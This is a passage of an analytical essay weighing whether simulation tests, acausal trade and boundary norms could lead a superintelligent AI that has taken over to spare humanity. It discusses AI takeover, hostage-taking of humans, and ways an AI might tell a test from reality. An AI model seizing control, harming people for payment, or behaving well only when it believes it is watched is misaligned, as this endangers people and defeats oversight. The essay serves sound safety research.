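How much would those civilizations have to pay? Suppose there are k of them for every civilization that loses control, all with equal resources. Each spends a share b of its resources on rewards, divided among n tests. There are then kn tests for every real takeover, and each test pays b/n. For every c that AIs give up in the real world, they gain

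kn × (b/n) = kb

in tests, so the offer is good enough if kb > c. If one civilization in ten keeps control, k is 1/9 and each has to spend nine billionths of its resources. If only one in a million does, each has to spend 0.1%.

The number of tests cancels out, which supports Soares's objection that running more simulations adds nothing to the offer. Matolcsi accepts this for an AI that maximizes expected utility. But he doubts that the first AI to take over will reason so strictly, and thinks a high probability of being in a test might influence it more than a small chance of a huge reward.

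An AI that mostly wants to survive might concede more. In the test, Matolcsi would guarantee survival to an AI that hands power to a successor loyal to the people, give a 50% chance to one that merely spares them, and give at most 25% to one that harms them. If an AI thinks there is a 50% chance that it is in a test, and would be safe in the real world whatever it did, its overall chances of survival under the three choices are 100%, 75% and at most 62.5%.

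### Could the agent tell?

Soares expects an AI to recognize the real world when it encounters it, because reality contains far more computing power than a simulation can and some feats are hard to fake. Simulators may be unable to show how a global stock market would react to superintelligent trades without simulating the brains of everyone who trades in it. Some problems, such as factoring certain large numbers, have answers that are easy to check but take enormous computing power to find.

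These are good reasons to think that people today couldn't fool an AI, but Matolcsi's simulators have the resources of many galaxies. They could also interfere with the AI's senses and even its thinking, though he has doubts about the ethics of this. And the AI fails the test if it puts effort into checking whether its world is real before making its commitment.

Soares also asks why a simulator would reward kindness to humans rather than skill at pursuing the AI's own goals, or filling the universe with tiny corkscrews. If every kind of conduct might be rewarded by some simulator, the incentives might cancel out and leave the AI to do what it already wanted. Matolcsi replies that the descendants of people who survived this period have an obvious reason to simulate it, while beings that value corkscrews don't. That seems right to me, but it only makes kind simulators more likely than any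 other particular kind.

An AI that won could also run its own simulations and reward AIs for ignoring the humans' offer. A commenter thought such AIs could run far more simulations than the humans could, because AIs would have won in most worlds. Matolcsi answered that the rewards would take more resources than the simulations. A paperclip maximizer gains only a planet's worth of resources from each AI it persuades, so it won't offer more than that, while some people would give up many planets to save one.

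The scheme suits an AI that has just taken over its makers' planet much better than it suits the agent at the star. That agent has already crossed interstellar space, so its simulators would have had to fake much more. It might have made Matolcsi's commitment early on, but the commitment protects only the agent's makers, so the agent could have passed the test and still dismantle every other inhabited planet it finds.

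### Trade without contact

Matolcsi regards his scheme as essentially a form of *acausal trade*, in which agents that cannot communicate cooperate by predicting what each other will do. A civilization that kept control of its AI might make some paperclips because it predicts that a distant paperclip maximizer will spare its own makers. The maximizer spares them because it predicts that the civilization will make the paperclips only if the makers are spared.

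Whether this makes sense depends on a dispute about a puzzle called Newcomb's problem. You can take a closed box, or take both the closed box and a second one that holds $1,000. A predictor has already put $1 million in the closed box if it expected you to take only that one, and left it empty otherwise. *Causal decision theory* tells you to take both, because nothing you do now can change what is inside. *Functional decision theory*, which Soares helped develop, tells you to choose as though you were also settling what the predictor foresaw. If the predictor is right with probability a, you should take only the closed box when

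a × $1,000,000 > (1 − a) × $1,000,000 + $1,000,

which means a > 50.05%. Suppose a distant civilization offers the agent a millionth of what it could reach, and sparing the planet costs it a billionth. The ratio is the same, so the civilization has to predict only slightly better than chance.

The reward has to depend on what the agent does. Soares wrote his essay partly to correct people who think that agents using such theories are naturally friendly to each other. If the other player in a prisoner's dilemma is a rock with "cooperate" painted on it, an agent using functional decision theory betrays the rock. It would also betray a civilization that was going to reward it regardless.

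How could two such civilizations predict each other without an endless chain of simulations inside simulations? Critch (2023), in *Acausal normalcy*, says they could reason about each other with proofs, and points to a result called Payor's lemma. Let x mean "we both cooperate", and write □x for "x is provable". Suppose both sides arrange to cooperate once they can prove that provable cooperation leads to cooperation, which makes this statement true by design:

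□(□x → x) → x.

Then x follows in a few steps:

1. If x is true, then □x → x is true as well, as a matter of logic.
2. So if x is provable, □x → x is provable too.
3. By the arrangement, □x therefore implies x.
4. Step 3 has just proved □x → x, so by the arrangement, they cooperate.

A reviewer whose comments appear at the end of Critch's essay agreed that abstract reasoning would usually replace simulation, but doubted that the essay uses the right mathematics. Searching for proofs is impractical, and the reviewer didn't know how to extend the arguments much beyond toy versions of the prisoner's dilemma.

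The agent may also reject acausal trade altogether. *On Functional Decision Theory* considers a version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, and argues that it is rational to take both, even though people who take one usually leave richer. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* adds that agents which reason acausally won't necessarily gain more material resources than others, so we can't assume that competition favors them. An agent might have spread across many stars without ever considering anyone it couldn't meet. Simulations may help here, because a causal decision theorist that thinks it might be in a test has an ordinary reason to behave well.

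### How many civilizations could pay?

The most likely trading partners might be luckier versions of the same civilization. According to the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, the world keeps splitting into branches in which small events turn out differently, and in some of these people may have kept control of their AI. Commenting on Matolcsi's essay, Soares warned that such branches could be extremely rare. Giving humanity a 50% chance doesn't imply that half of the branches survive, because the estimate may only reflect ignorance about which outcome is already nearly certain. If it would take 75 lucky coin tosses to turn failure into success, about one branch in 4 × 10²² survives. The reachable universe contains roughly that many stars, so even if the survivors traded away everything they had, they could barely secure one star for each failed branch.

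Greenblatt replied that this was hard to reconcile with Soares's choice of work. Suppose Soares's existence lowers the chance of an AI takeover by one in ten billion. A small quantum event before his birth could have determined whether he was born, so such events must be able to change the outcome in far more than one branch in 4 × 10²². Soares largely accepted this for branches that split off 50 years ago, but said he had meant his figure to apply to people who can already see a takeover happening.

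Greenblatt's figure isn't comforting either, and he admitted that trade would be difficult if only one branch in ten billion survived (k = 10⁻¹⁰). To offer a billionth of their resources for each lost planet, survivors would need ten times everything they had. If keeping people as uploads took only a trillionth per planet, survivors could cover it with 1% of their resources.

Matolcsi doesn't think the payers have to be the same people, or even people who branched off recently. Any civilization that was once unsure whether it could control its AI might want this kind of insurance. Soares objected that more distant relatives have more doomed populations to help and less reason to choose this one. That is true, but k already includes this effect, since it is a comparison of all possible payers with all civilizations that need help.

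Soares had also argued that the payers couldn't tell which doomed civilizations were real, so they would waste most of their payments on imaginary ones. Matolcsi persuaded him to drop this objection while they were negotiating a bet. In the simplest version of the scheme, the payers watch real planets in their own territory and run their tests on any that are about to launch a dangerous AI. Soares then pointed out that the payers wouldn't need to hide. They could buy the makers from the AI for one star and give the makers another star to live on. The result would be the same as if the AI had given its makers a star during a test and received two in return, so in his view the scheme amounts to selling people to nearby aliens.

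### Why pay for these people?

Soares asks, "Why us, rather than giant gold obelisks?" Anyone rich enough to pay the agent could buy many other things, and other AIs may be making offers too. One might promise to turn two of its planets into paperclips if the agent turns one of its own into staples. Such offers would make the planet's matter more valuable to the agent, so it would want more in return for sparing the people. But buyers can have staples or obelisks made from any rock, while these people exist only on this planet. Rival buyers might double the price, but only to two billionths.

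That is why Christiano and Greenblatt think a few civilizations willing to trade for strangers' survival could be enough. Christiano argues in the comments on *But why would the AI kill us?* that even doubtful decision-theoretic reasons for cooperating matter when the AI would give up so little. He expects humans would trade away much more than a billionth of a universe to survive. Suppose one civilization in ten keeps control of its AI, one in 1,000 of those cares about saving strangers, and each that cares devotes a ten-thousandth of its resources to it. The civilizations that keep control then devote an average of 10⁻⁷ of their resources, so kb is about 1.1 × 10⁻⁸, eleven times the one-billionth needed.

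They also have to keep their promise after the danger has passed. Matolcsi promises to do so, but worries that once he is richer and safer he will decide the planets have better uses. A commenter replied that people can't bind their future selves, and compared his promise to a child's vow to spend every dollar they ever earn on comic books. Matolcsi thought an adult probably would honor the vow if the child had asked for only one hundred-millionth of the money. The commenter wasn't convinced, since people who already have everything they need might still put every galaxy toward what they value most.

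I think some third party would probably reward an agent for sparing other minds. I am much less sure that the agent would believe in such parties and count their rewards as a reason to act. A reader of Greenblatt's notes gave a 1% chance that trade with surviving branches would make an AI care at all, while Greenblatt gave 85% for all the motives together. Neither estimate is based on a model.

### Respect for boundaries

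Critch thinks that dealing with distant partners one at a time is inefficient. He suggests that a civilization should instead work out which norms most others would reward or tolerate, and follow those. Few civilizations care about paperclips, but every living thing has a boundary to protect. *«Boundaries», Part 1* (Critch, 2022) calls boundaries a key concept missing from utility theory. A boundary is anything that roughly separates cause and effect inside a region from what goes on outside, such as a cell membrane, a fence, a firewall or a national border. Respecting it means crossing only with the consent of whoever is inside, so aliens would need humanity's consent before visiting Earth.

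This norm would protect the people at the star better than most forms of kindness, because it forbids the agent to replace them with people it likes more. It could also matter to an agent that rejects acausal reasoning, if powerful neighbors might see what it did. *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that a superintelligence has no practical reason to keep its word to people who can't punish it, but powerful neighbors could. If the agent thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that they will punish it, it should spare the planet when the punishment would take more than a millionth of its resources.

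But strangers might not care how the agent treats the weak. An equal might want to know whether the agent keeps treaties with other equals, and might learn little about that from how it treated a planet that couldn't resist. The review of Critch's essay makes a similar point about acausal norms. An agent with less to fear from others needs less protection, and humans may not be advanced enough for the norms to cover them. Humans might even have disqualified themselves by how they treat animals.

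A comment on *Acausal normalcy* connects it to evidential cooperation in large worlds, in which an agent treats its own choice as evidence of what similar agents elsewhere will choose, so if it cooperates, they probably do too. The commenter suggests that only those who honestly try to follow the norms would be included. Christiano thinks this kind of reasoning is enough to make an AI care a tiny bit about anything that matters a lot to an evolved civilization, while Soares says it has seemed like mumbo-jumbo whenever he has looked at it closely. Critch strongly suspects that AI systems wouldn't automatically discover and obey such norms, and says his essay, *Acausal normalcy*, doesn't solve AI safety.

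### Payments for harm

Someone could also pay the agent to hurt people. Greenblatt notes that an AI might do this to carry out its own threat or that of someone who had hired it, and that the result would probably be worse than death. The more a kind civilization is known to pay for the safety of strangers, the more valuable those strangers are as hostages. Threatening them might also take few resources, since an agent that doesn't care about them will keep them alive and miserable for anyone who reimburses it.

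Soares argues that agents using his kind of decision theory don't give in to threats, because giving in invites more of them. He considers humans who threaten to create many miserable copies of an AI if it betrays humanity. He thinks the AI would ignore this threat unless the humans would carry it out even when they knew it couldn't work, which they would have little reason to do. Matolcsi avoids making threats, partly on moral grounds. In his tests, even an AI that fails usually gets a computer to run on, and he wants every simulated AI to end up glad to exist.

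If most powerful civilizations ignored threats, taking hostages would bring little profit. These civilizations would have to keep refusing even when the hostages were real, and still be willing to pay agents that spared people without making a threat. It can be hard to tell whether an agent is making a threat. One that says "I will use this planet unless you pay me" may be describing what it would do anyway, or it may have gone to the planet only because it heard that someone was paying.
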